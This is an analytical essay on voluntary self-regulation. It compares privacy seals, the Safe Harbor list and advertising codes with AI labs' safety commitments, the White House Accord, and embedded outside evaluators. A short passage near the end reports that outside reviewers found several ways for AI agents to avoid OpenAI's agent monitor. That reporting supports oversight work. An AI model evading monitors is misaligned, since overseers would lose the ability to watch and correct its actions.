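*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the case in the third row. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory hoped to gain. When the risk per laboratory is fixed, each laboratory may put less into the race as rivals join, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calibrates.

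A promise can also belong in more than one row. Under a promise to keep data safe, the risks at each firm add up as long as every firm agrees on which data need care. But if nine firms treat a month of reading about chemotherapy as sensitive and the tenth does not, the tenth may sell the record without a security breach and without violating its code. A data broker needs only one seller, so the narrowest definition determines how well that fact is protected.

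### Firms outside the codes

Averages over the signatories leave out companies that did not sign. According to Stelling and colleagues, Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had signed but still not published a framework when the revised study came out in 2026.

If a sixth company with an equally capable model and no safeguards joined the five in the cyberattack example, the average rate would fall from 84% to 70%, but a misuser could choose the model without safeguards and face no obstacle. Downloadable models come close to this case, because users run them on their own machines and can remove the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that such models were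 just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

If that gap holds for a particular dangerous skill, refusals by every leading company delay its spread by about four months. This delay is still useful, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair flaws. But a code among the leading companies can only delay the spread, and the length of the delay depends on companies that did not sign it.

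### Why a lax reading pays

A vague term lets members of the same code bear very different costs. Suppose a code's badge brings each member an extra $5 million a year in sales. A strict reading of the code costs $8 million a year in testing, delays and lost business, and a lax reading costs $1 million. Customers see the same badge either way, so the strict member loses $3 million a year and the lax member gains $4 million. The strict member can do better by leaving the code, and better still by adopting the lax reading. Either choice lowers the standard behind the badge, and customers cannot tell this from the badge itself.

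Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof's example, from 1970, is the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car, and the owners of good cars keep them. A code with open terms has a similar problem when outsiders cannot see how each member interprets it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure among AI developers. Because outsiders can rarely compare or audit the thresholds, a company can release a model quickly while claiming commitments like those of its rivals, who then feel pressure to match its pace. The White House Accord does little to relieve this pressure. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the Accord's audits can lower risk by increasing safety work, but they do not slow the race because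 each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

### The TRUSTe seal

Website seals are the best-measured case of adverse selection in a voluntary code. TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, charged websites a fee to display its privacy seal, and in 1999 the FTC pointed to such seals as an alternative to regulation. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

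He took about half a million of the most visited websites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each site a new e-mail address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on isolated computers and checked for spyware. SiteAdvisor judged 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%).

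A seal is a useful sign of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

Edelman considered the objection that sites with seals are more complicated and so have more ways to fail an automated test. When he compared only sites that offered downloads or e-mail sign-ups, the difference shrank but remained. He also found that TRUSTe's membership had grown worse. SiteAdvisor later judged none of its 28 members from January 1998 untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members from January 2006. The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% in the main sample, presumably because it includes members too obscure for that sample. Edelman had no ratings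 from the 1990s, so he had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. More importantly, SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict, so a site could fail the test without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that most users would side with SiteAdvisor when the two disagreed about a site. He is probably right, but this is also the problem with an open term, because visitors took "trust" to mean much more than the members had promised.

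TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change its policies or practices first. Both points may be true, but they don't rebut the comparison, since a site can correct its privacy notice and still send junk mail. The FTC later took action against TRUSTe for missing yearly checks it had promised.

BBBOnLine, a stricter seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory record on complaints. SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample untrustworthy, about 1%, compared with 2.5% of other sites. With so few sites, the difference could be chance, but there was no sign of adverse selection. However, the strictness limited the seal's reach. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants,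 and eventually closed the programme to new ones.

AI developers differ from the websites in Edelman's study in ways that should weaken adverse selection. There are perhaps two dozen of them, journalists and researchers watch them closely, and scorecards like SaferAI's make differences in wording visible. But differences in conduct are still hard to see, and nobody screens the companies that sign an AI code, while TRUSTe at least turned some applicants away.

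### Does variety help good practice spread?

The science of testing is immature, which is also an argument for letting companies use different definitions. A mistake in a single required definition would affect every company, while better ideas can spread if each company tries its own. Anthropic hoped for something like this in 2023, when it published the first safety framework and described its aim as a "race to the top".

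Firms' frameworks have converged since 2024. METR found three frameworks to compare in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and all twelve described safeguards and some form of accountability. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, said in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that at first companies "weren't even writing down their plans". In October 2024, SaferAI gave Google DeepMind twice Meta's score, but by July 2025 Meta scored higher.

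Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for other companies' safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built filters for dangerous biology questions similar to Anthropic's. The timing is consistent with imitation, but the Seoul commitments also obliged signatories to write frameworks, so imitation is only part of the explanation. Williams and Freund point out that governments have since drawn on the frameworks in writing laws.

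The companies' policies have converged mostly in their section headings. Companies still choose different risks to cover. For example, Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation and Meta does not. Levels of protection have not risen steadily either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce the dangers of AI, graded the leading companies, and none got more than a C+. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts".

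One practice that did spread was making safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's policy already had such a clause, and Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted one during 2025. Each company has an argument for it, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But when four companies measure themselves against one another, a lapse by one lowers the standard for the rest. When companies experiment with different policies, they copy the practices that suit them, and some of those practices make people less safe.

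Experiments also need results that people can compare. Companies run many of their tests privately and define success differently, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether one company's threshold works better than another's. Catastrophes are rare, so a company that has had none in three years may have been careful or lucky. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped with biology, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared before the trial ended.

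Variety is still useful to the companies themselves. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as tools for learning inside a company than as promises outsiders can enforce. Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's retreat on similar grounds, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. They add that the outcome depends partly on how other companies react.

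Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard for cyberattacks, above which companies could go on experimenting. A model would trigger extra safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. Of the six models they compared, the four released before April 2026 never finished, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

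Their rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But with the method they chose, one success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%, which is enough to trigger them. Requiring two or three successes would fix this.

It is harder to agree on how strong the safeguards should be. Anterola and colleagues roughly estimate that a company with such a model would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of what public access would cause to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. None of the five imaginary companies, with their rates of 50% to 95%, would manage that. The 1.5% figure depends on an uncertain estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime and on the researchers' guesses about how well restrictions work. Outsiders can already run the simulated attack, but to replace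 the guesses they would need the companies' records, such as how often a false identity gets past the checks on new customers or how often a user evades monitoring.

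## How compliance is monitored

A company's compliance records stay private unless it publishes them or lets outsiders inspect them. The people who know most about whether a company keeps its promises usually work for it, while independent critics usually see only what it chooses to publish. Few monitors are therefore both independent and well informed.

### Firms that report on themselves

The cheapest form of monitoring is self-reporting, in which the signatory pays for the check, examines itself using its own definitions, and decides what to publish. The US–EU Safe Harbor worked this way from 2000 until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015. European law restricted the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection, so the US Department of Commerce kept a list of American firms that had certified themselves as following seven privacy principles and had to renew that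 certification every year.

Connolly (2008) checked the whole Safe Harbor list for *The US Safe Harbor*, a report by the Australian privacy consultancy Galexia. The list had 1,597 entries when he downloaded it, although the US Department of Commerce was claiming nearly 1,700 members. After he removed duplicates, firms that collected no European data and firms whose certification had lapsed, 1,109 remained. He tested these against only one of the seven principles, which required firms to offer an independent way of settling complaints, and 348 passed. Most of the failures were elementary. The privacy policies of 127 firms never mentioned the Safe Harbor, and those of another 279 did not explain who would settle a dispute.

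The principle required an "affordable" way of settling complaints, and Connolly had to decide what that meant. He ruled out two American arbitration services, one of which charged at least $1,430 per case. This removed 107 firms. If he had accepted those prices, at most 455 firms would have passed, still well under half of the current members.

His best-known finding was that 206 firms falsely claimed on their websites to belong to the Safe Harbor. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year, and the oldest dated from 2003. Many of the firms had probably let their certification lapse and forgotten to change their websites, but a European customer would have been misled either way. Anybody could have found the false claims by comparing a website with a public list, which required no interpretation. The European Commission had already warned about weak compliance in 2004,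 when it found that fewer than half of the firms it sampled had privacy policies reflecting all seven principles.

### Review by the code's own staff

Under the Network Advertising Initiative (2024) Framework, each member of the trade association fills in an annual questionnaire and discusses it with the association's staff in an interview. Staff read the member's public privacy notice, its product descriptions and the pages where people can object to the use of their data. They also check that the member has a written data governance programme, which should cover how it handles people's requests and vets its suppliers.

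The staff therefore see documents and hear explanations, but the Framework does not require them to inspect the data or test whether an opt-out works. The advertising company that treats a month of reading about chemotherapy as ordinary data would pass, even if it ignored the staff's advice to add cancer to its list.

The Framework's last principle is the easiest to satisfy. It requires each member to "demonstrate its alignment with its commitments and legal obligations", and staff check this by confirming that the member returned the questionnaire and attended the interview.

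Members fund the association, and the Framework does not provide for publishing what staff find about a particular firm. Keeping these findings private has some advantages. A company may be franker with a reviewer who will not publish its answers, and staff who interview dozens of competitors can see which has an unusual policy. But members' customers, and the people whose data members hold, cannot tell a member that passed easily from one that received a long list of recommendations.

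### Seals and accredited monitors

A firm that wants a seal pays for the review, and visitors see only the result. Edelman's finding against TRUSTe's seal depended on a wide reading of "trust", but Connolly's evidence is narrower and harder to dispute. Of the 206 firms that falsely claimed to belong to the Safe Harbor, seal companies had accredited 36 as current members, and 26 of those accreditations came from TRUSTe. The seal companies could have caught these errors by checking the department's list.

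A badge also doesn't show how much a firm has promised. In 2008, 26 firms displayed a Safe Harbor logo that the Department of Commerce had recently issued, and only 13 of them passed Connolly's test. The logo was the same for all members, although most had promised to protect only one or two categories of data, such as their employees' records.

Under EU data protection law, a public authority oversees the bodies that monitor industry codes. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets an industry write a code of conduct and ask a national authority to approve it. The code also needs a monitoring body, which must show the authority that it is expert, independent and free of conflicts of interest before it can be accredited. The body decides which firms are eligible, reviews them periodically and handles complaints. In 2021, Belgium's authority approved a code for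 cloud computing and accredited a body called SCOPE Europe to monitor it. SCOPE Europe publishes a register of the services it has found compliant. Members still pay for the monitoring, as they would for a seal, but the authority can withdraw the accreditation of a body that is too lenient with them.

Vague terms also cause fewer problems under this arrangement because the regulation defines many of the important ones. It lists the kinds of data that need special protection, including health data, and in 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data can fall into these categories even if they reveal something like sexual orientation only indirectly. If a monitoring body interprets the law too narrowly, the authority can correct it, and a court can correct the authority.

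### Scoring companies from public evidence

Outside researchers don't need permission to check whether companies follow a code, and the companies don't usually pay them to do it. However, the researchers see only public evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

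One study divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave each company one point or none for each indicator. It counted only material the company itself had released by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

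In the vaguest commitment, companies promised "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse of a company's products. To check this, the researchers looked at whether a company's documents named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, because they had included the team's assessments in their preparations for launching a model and had authorised it to block malicious users. OpenAI failed, although it had the highest overall score.

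This test is much better than the original wording, but "adequate" is still open to interpretation. The researchers also had to decide for themselves that either money or authority would be enough. The White House Accord of 2026 again asks companies to "empower" an internal team, so an outsider checking that clause would have to make the same choices.

The average company scored 54%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on watermarks, averaging 92%, but that average is inflated because companies that made no pictures or sound passed automatically. The eight companies with models that make pictures or sound averaged 84%.

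Working from the same documents, the two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%) for whether companies had kept their commitments. If both had awarded points at random 54% of the time, they would have agreed on about half, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect. They attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. When a company assesses its own compliance, there is no second scorer to disagree with its interpretation.

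The method measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence. A company with excellent security would score zero for protecting model weights if it disclosed nothing about it, and Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every detail could make the weights easier to steal. Several of the 11 companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own.

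A score of zero is stronger evidence of inaction on some commitments than on others. Eight companies scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders who report faults in AI systems. A reward scheme is useless if nobody hears about it, so a lack of public evidence is a fairly strong sign that a company did nothing.

Points can also be misleading. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the commitment included no way to weigh the two.

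Some companies had published their own accounts of how they kept the commitments. Meta counted its publications about its models as information sharing, but the researchers required more than public disclosure for that commitment. Salesforce cited its reward scheme for reporting faults but did not make clear that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they had done to meet each part. Anthropic already had a similar web page. Readers can dispute particular claims on the page, though it reflects Anthropic's own view of what counts as keeping a promise.

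### What an audit measures against

An auditor can examine records that people compiling a scorecard never see, but the value of the audit depends on the standard it uses. Suppose two advertising companies each sell the same 200 audiences (groups of people an advertiser can target), and an auditor checks whether the companies obtained consent for the sensitive ones. Company A's list of sensitive topics is much shorter than Company B's. The auditor first uses each company's own list and then a list that both must follow.

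| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Audiences that are sensitive under its own policy | 40 | 100 |
| Of these, audiences with consent | 40 | 90 |
| Result against its own policy | 100% | 90% |
| Audiences that are sensitive under the shared list | 70 | 70 |
| Of these, audiences with consent | 40 | 70 |
| Result against the shared list | 57% | 100% |

Company A gets a perfect report in the first audit, although it has no consent for 30 of the audiences on the shared list. Company B looks worse because it set itself a harder task, and its ten failures all concern audiences that are not on the shared list. Customers who saw only the first results would choose the less protective company. Company B could also improve its result by shortening its own list, without asking anyone else for consent.

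An audit against a company's own policy is still useful because it can show that the company does not do what it tells the public, which matters wherever the law forbids misleading claims. It also suits a field in which nobody yet knows the right standard. But readers have to understand the audit's limits, and the company has to publish its policy so that they can judge the policy too.

Some audits combine the two approaches by testing controls the company designed against criteria it did not choose. In a SOC 2 examination, which business customers often demand of software suppliers, an accountant applies criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that pairs this examination with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Desai's firm sells such audits, so she has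 a commercial interest in their spread, although her point about standards does not depend on it.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

The Accord's external auditor is to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so the audit is against the company's own policy. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and The National Law Review notes that the government neither selects nor approves auditors.

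Desai argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. For example, an evaluator might agree to leave the largest risks out of its scope, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. An evaluator might also review controls it had helped to design. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent reviews of their work.

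Since 2002, American law has made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's financial auditor, and has barred the auditor from selling that company many kinds of consulting. Under the Accord, the independent directors receive the auditor's report, but the text does not make them responsible for choosing the auditor. The signatories could close part of the gap by giving them that responsibility.

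Who pays the auditor probably matters too. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Industrial plants there hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. The auditors also had a numerical limit to test against, which made their errors easy to detect. If a code only requires "robust" controls, an auditor could be just as lenient without reporting anything false.

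Under the timetable agreed in December, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work with no standards to test against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The directors aim to hold their first review by the end of January, possibly before any auditor has reported to them.

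According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, a government working group led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also oversees how companies carry out the Accord. The wider task force has a 120-day term. If that term began with its first meeting on 15 October, it will end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline. Clayton described the task as making sure that the companies implement the Accord and staying "in dialogue" with them, which is weaker oversight than inspecting their records.

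### Outside reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories had started to arrange outside reviews before the December deadlines. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Both companies later linked their arrangements to the Accord.

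The table gives the main reviews of 2026. In every case the company being reviewed arranged the review or invited the reviewers in.

| Company | Reviewer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, six people | Office, laptops and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR's own findings, without Anthropic's approval; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |
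| OpenAI | Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit, on the Hugging Face break-in | Six days on site over three visits | A public report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, six people | Four months; selected models and records, and staff whom OpenAI chooses | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI | METR, on one large training run | Samples of the model, and training and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
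| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks; OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Selected findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and certain details of a model's architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly (UA.News, *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR accepts no money from AI companies and depends on donors and public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

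Anthropic has also published criteria for its evaluators, who should be experts and hold no shares in the company they assess, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists the other criteria: no financial or operational dependence on the company, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR presumably needs Anthropic's continued consent, so a reviewer that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access.

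Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits its criteria less well. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to want the technology to look safe. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

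OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names its four reviewers and sets out procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each review needs. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual reviewers and the staff they may interview. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the reviewers' own announcements also describe the main restrictions.

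*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

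The commentary's more important criticism is that none of the four reviewers is asked to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI's tests would detect it, which may well be more urgent. But favourable reports from all four would not show whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework when it released Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, described verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments as part of an embedded evaluator's job.

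Even short reviews with good access can find faults that no scorecard would reveal. In 2026 two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reported in October that the researchers had found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They could identify these faults without a definition of "robust", because a monitor that an agent can avoid has failed at its purpose. Too little time can still weaken a review. The reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material to cover in six days that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

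### Employees who speak out

An employee may know things that a company would never show an auditor, such as what a manager said when a test went badly. Whistleblowers act on their own initiative and bear the consequences themselves, often losing their jobs. Contracts can discourage people from speaking even after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to threaten former staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them.

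Outside reviewers can give employees a safer way to raise concerns, depending on the rules for contact between them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Such an employee therefore can't report a problem through Apollo without the company knowing. OpenAI replied that reviewers may ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for such reviews exist yet.

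Three OpenAI safety employees spoke out after the company dismissed them in 2026. According to thezvi, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during outside work on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised employee-like access. All three thought the company was retreating from that promise. Losing their jobs may have made them judge OpenAI more harshly, but the published terms support them on the main point, since the reviewers cannot read the company's internal messages and can interview only some of its staff.

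Altman promised reviewers "employee-like access" without specifying which kind of employee he meant. A member of OpenAI's safety staff can read internal messages and talk to almost anybody, while a contractor hired for a single project may be able to do neither. Balesni's account is good evidence that OpenAI's staff understood the phrase more broadly than the company later applied it, but it cannot prove a breach because nobody had written down what the phrase meant.

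## What a code can do to a member that breaks it

When a monitor finds a breach, the people who run a code can ask the member privately to fix it, name the member publicly, suspend it, expel it or refer it to a regulator. The NAI's 2020 code allowed all five. According to NAI's *Compliance* page, staff who found that a member had "materially violated" the code could recommend sanctions to the board of directors, and the board might let the member respond. If the board agreed, it could suspend or expel the member, name it publicly and refer the matter to the FTC.

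The advertising industry also has an accountability programme, run by the non-profit BBB National Programs for a coalition of trade associations that includes the NAI. The programme enforces the coalition's principles against the whole industry. The law firm ZwillGen noted that this includes firms that never subscribed to the principles, "at least, by its own fiat". The programme therefore has no membership to revoke and relies on publicity and referral.

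The AI codes can do much less to a member that breaks them. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House Accord has a procedure for dealing with a company that fails to keep its commitments. Seoul's signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, which is a very definite duty. Several never did, and the text includes no way to remove them. Under the Accord, the closest thing to a sanction is the duty of each company's own directors to have problems fixed. The White House could put political pressure on a company that annoyed it, but no rules set when it could do so or how far it could go.

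| Code | Private correction | Public naming | Suspension or expulsion | Referral to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAI code, 2020 to 2023 | Yes | For material breaches | Both | To the FTC |
| NAI Framework, since 2025 | Yes | Not mentioned | Termination of membership | Not mentioned |
| Accountability programme, since 2011 | Yes | In most cases | No members to expel | To any suitable agency |
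| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |
| White House Accord, 2026 | By the company's own directors | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure |

The NAI gave up most of its sanctions when it replaced its code. Its *Privacy Review Program* page presents the annual review as a benefit of membership. The NAI "reserves the right to terminate" the membership of a company that refuses the review, or that fails to meet a principle and cannot or will not fix the problem. The principles require members to handle data in line with their legal obligations, so a member that breaks the law on sensitive data has probably broken a principle too. But the staff who enforce the principles do not determine whether a member is meeting its legal obligations, so they will not decide whether it has broken that principle.

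Milder sanctions suit a programme that mainly gives advice. But the NAI still distinguishes itself from other trade associations by saying that its members "undergo independent review", although the reviewers are its own staff.

### How often codes punish anyone

According to NAI's *2015 Annual Compliance Report*, the association had about 100 members and used none of its sanctions that year, though all were available. Staff found some small breaches, such as e-mail links that did not work, and the members agreed to fix them. Staff also investigated several possible material breaches. In each case, staff or the board concluded either that the member had not broken the code or that the code did not yet apply.

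One member had faced public accusations of tracking people by means other than cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, without clearly telling them or giving them a proper choice. The board decided that the alleged tracking took place only on mobile devices, where the NAI was not yet enforcing its code. The report does not name the member, but the description fits Turn, an advertising company. ProPublica revealed in January 2015 that Turn was using an identifier attached to Verizon customers' mobile traffic to restore cookies the customers had deleted. Turn settled FTC charges over its tracking in December 2016.

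The NAI reserved sanctions for wilful or material breaches, and "material" was vague. It argued that problems members fixed early would not affect enough people to become material. A breach could therefore count as minor partly because the member stopped when staff noticed it. This is sensible for a broken link, but it also meant a firm could break a rule until somebody caught it and still avoid publicity. In an earlier account of its procedures, the NAI said it did not name a company over a technical fault in its opt-out unless it considered the breach material.

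The accountability programme names firms much more often. BBB National Programs' *DAAP Decisions and Guidance* lists 98 formal decisions from 2011 to 2025 and names the company in each one, including Facebook, Microsoft's advertising business and BMW. It also lists at least 30 cases that the programme closed without identifying the firm. Formal decisions fell from 12 in 2019 to three in 2025.

Referral is much rarer. By May 2014 the programme had concluded 32 formal inquiries, and every company had followed its recommendations. It then made its first referral, described in BBB National Programs' *SunTrust Bank Referred to the CFPB for Refusal to Participate in Self-Regulation* (2014). Staff had seen what looked like advertising companies collecting data on the bank's website and asked whether it was giving visitors the required notice. SunTrust repeatedly declined to take part, saying that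 its government regulators already consumed "all of our allocated resources". The programme referred it to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. American Banker's *SunTrust Referred to CFPB over Online Ad Practices* reports that the bank's spokesman called the challenge "unfounded" and said its website complied with the law. The notice was the industry's own requirement, so the website may well have complied with the law without it.

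By April 2019 the programme had taken 100 public actions, and the "vast majority" of companies had made the changes it recommended, according to BBB National Programs' *First 100 Actions* (2019). More than half of the cases concerned "enhanced notice", a link separate from the privacy policy that tells people about tracking and how to refuse it. Adding a link costs a company little, so the high rate of cooperation is weak evidence that firms fear the programme.

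Some companies did more. Mbayu, in *Digital Advertising & Consumer Privacy*, describes how Azerion, which ran a games site with content for children, moved the children to a separate section with no advertising or chat. The retailer SHEIN removed an endlessly scrolling page that had kept visitors from reaching the links at the bottom. But Azerion had already been the subject of a decision in 2021, and Etsy and the advertising agency Initiative also appear twice in the list. The later cases may have concerned different duties, but the published procedure has no heavier penalty for a firm with an earlier decision against it.

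Being named also does a firm fairly little harm. In March 2026 the programme found that adverts served by Audiomob, a London company, gave people no clear way to learn about the tracking or opt out of it. Audiomob added the missing links, and BBB National Programs' *Final Decision* (2026) ends with the outcome "Practices voluntarily corrected" and a statement from Audiomob that it was pleased to be recognised as compliant. Three months earlier, the programme had found three similar faults on the website of a large consumer goods company, which was already fixing them. BBB National Programs' *Administrative Closure* (2025) does not name that company. The programme's procedure also allows an "administrative disposition" in such cases, which does name the firm, but the programme did not explain why it chose the anonymous form.

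### Why the people who run codes hold back

Trade associations depend on members' fees, and members often judge one another's compliance. AOL, for example, held a seat on the NAI's board, which would have voted on any sanction, and Freund worked at AOL before she became the NAI's president. Expelling a firm costs the association that firm's fee and ends whatever influence it had over the firm, so the people whose data the firm holds may be worse off.

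A member can also leave. The FTC warned in 2000 that self-regulation could not deal with "drop-outs". Nine companies signed the NAI's founding document that year, but only two were members in 2002, according to *The National Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a critical study for the World Privacy Forum, a public interest research group. An association with so few members has a strong reason not to expel one.

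Expulsion can achieve little, as the earlier example of a badge worth $5 million a year shows. The strict member lost $3 million a year and the lax member gained $4 million. An expelled firm gives up the badge but also avoids the costs of complying, so it breaks even. Even if the association caught and expelled every lax member, a firm would still do better outside the code than following it strictly.

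Now suppose that the badge is worth $10 million, so that a strict member gains $2 million and a lax one $9 million. If the association expels a lax member with probability *p*, before the member has earned anything from the badge, the lax member's expected gain is 9(1 − *p*) million dollars. This is less than $2 million only if *p* is greater than 7/9, or about 78%. If public naming also costs an expelled firm $20 million in lost business, the expected gain is 9(1 − *p*) − 20*p* million dollars, and the strict reading is more profitable once *p* exceeds about 24%.

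Publicity can therefore deter much more than expulsion, but only if membership is worth more to a firm than strict compliance costs. With the $5 million badge, the threat of losing $20 million makes a lax reading unprofitable once the chance of being caught passes about 17%, but the firm then does better to leave the code than to follow it strictly. An association that toughens its sanctions without making membership more valuable may end up with fewer members and no better conduct.

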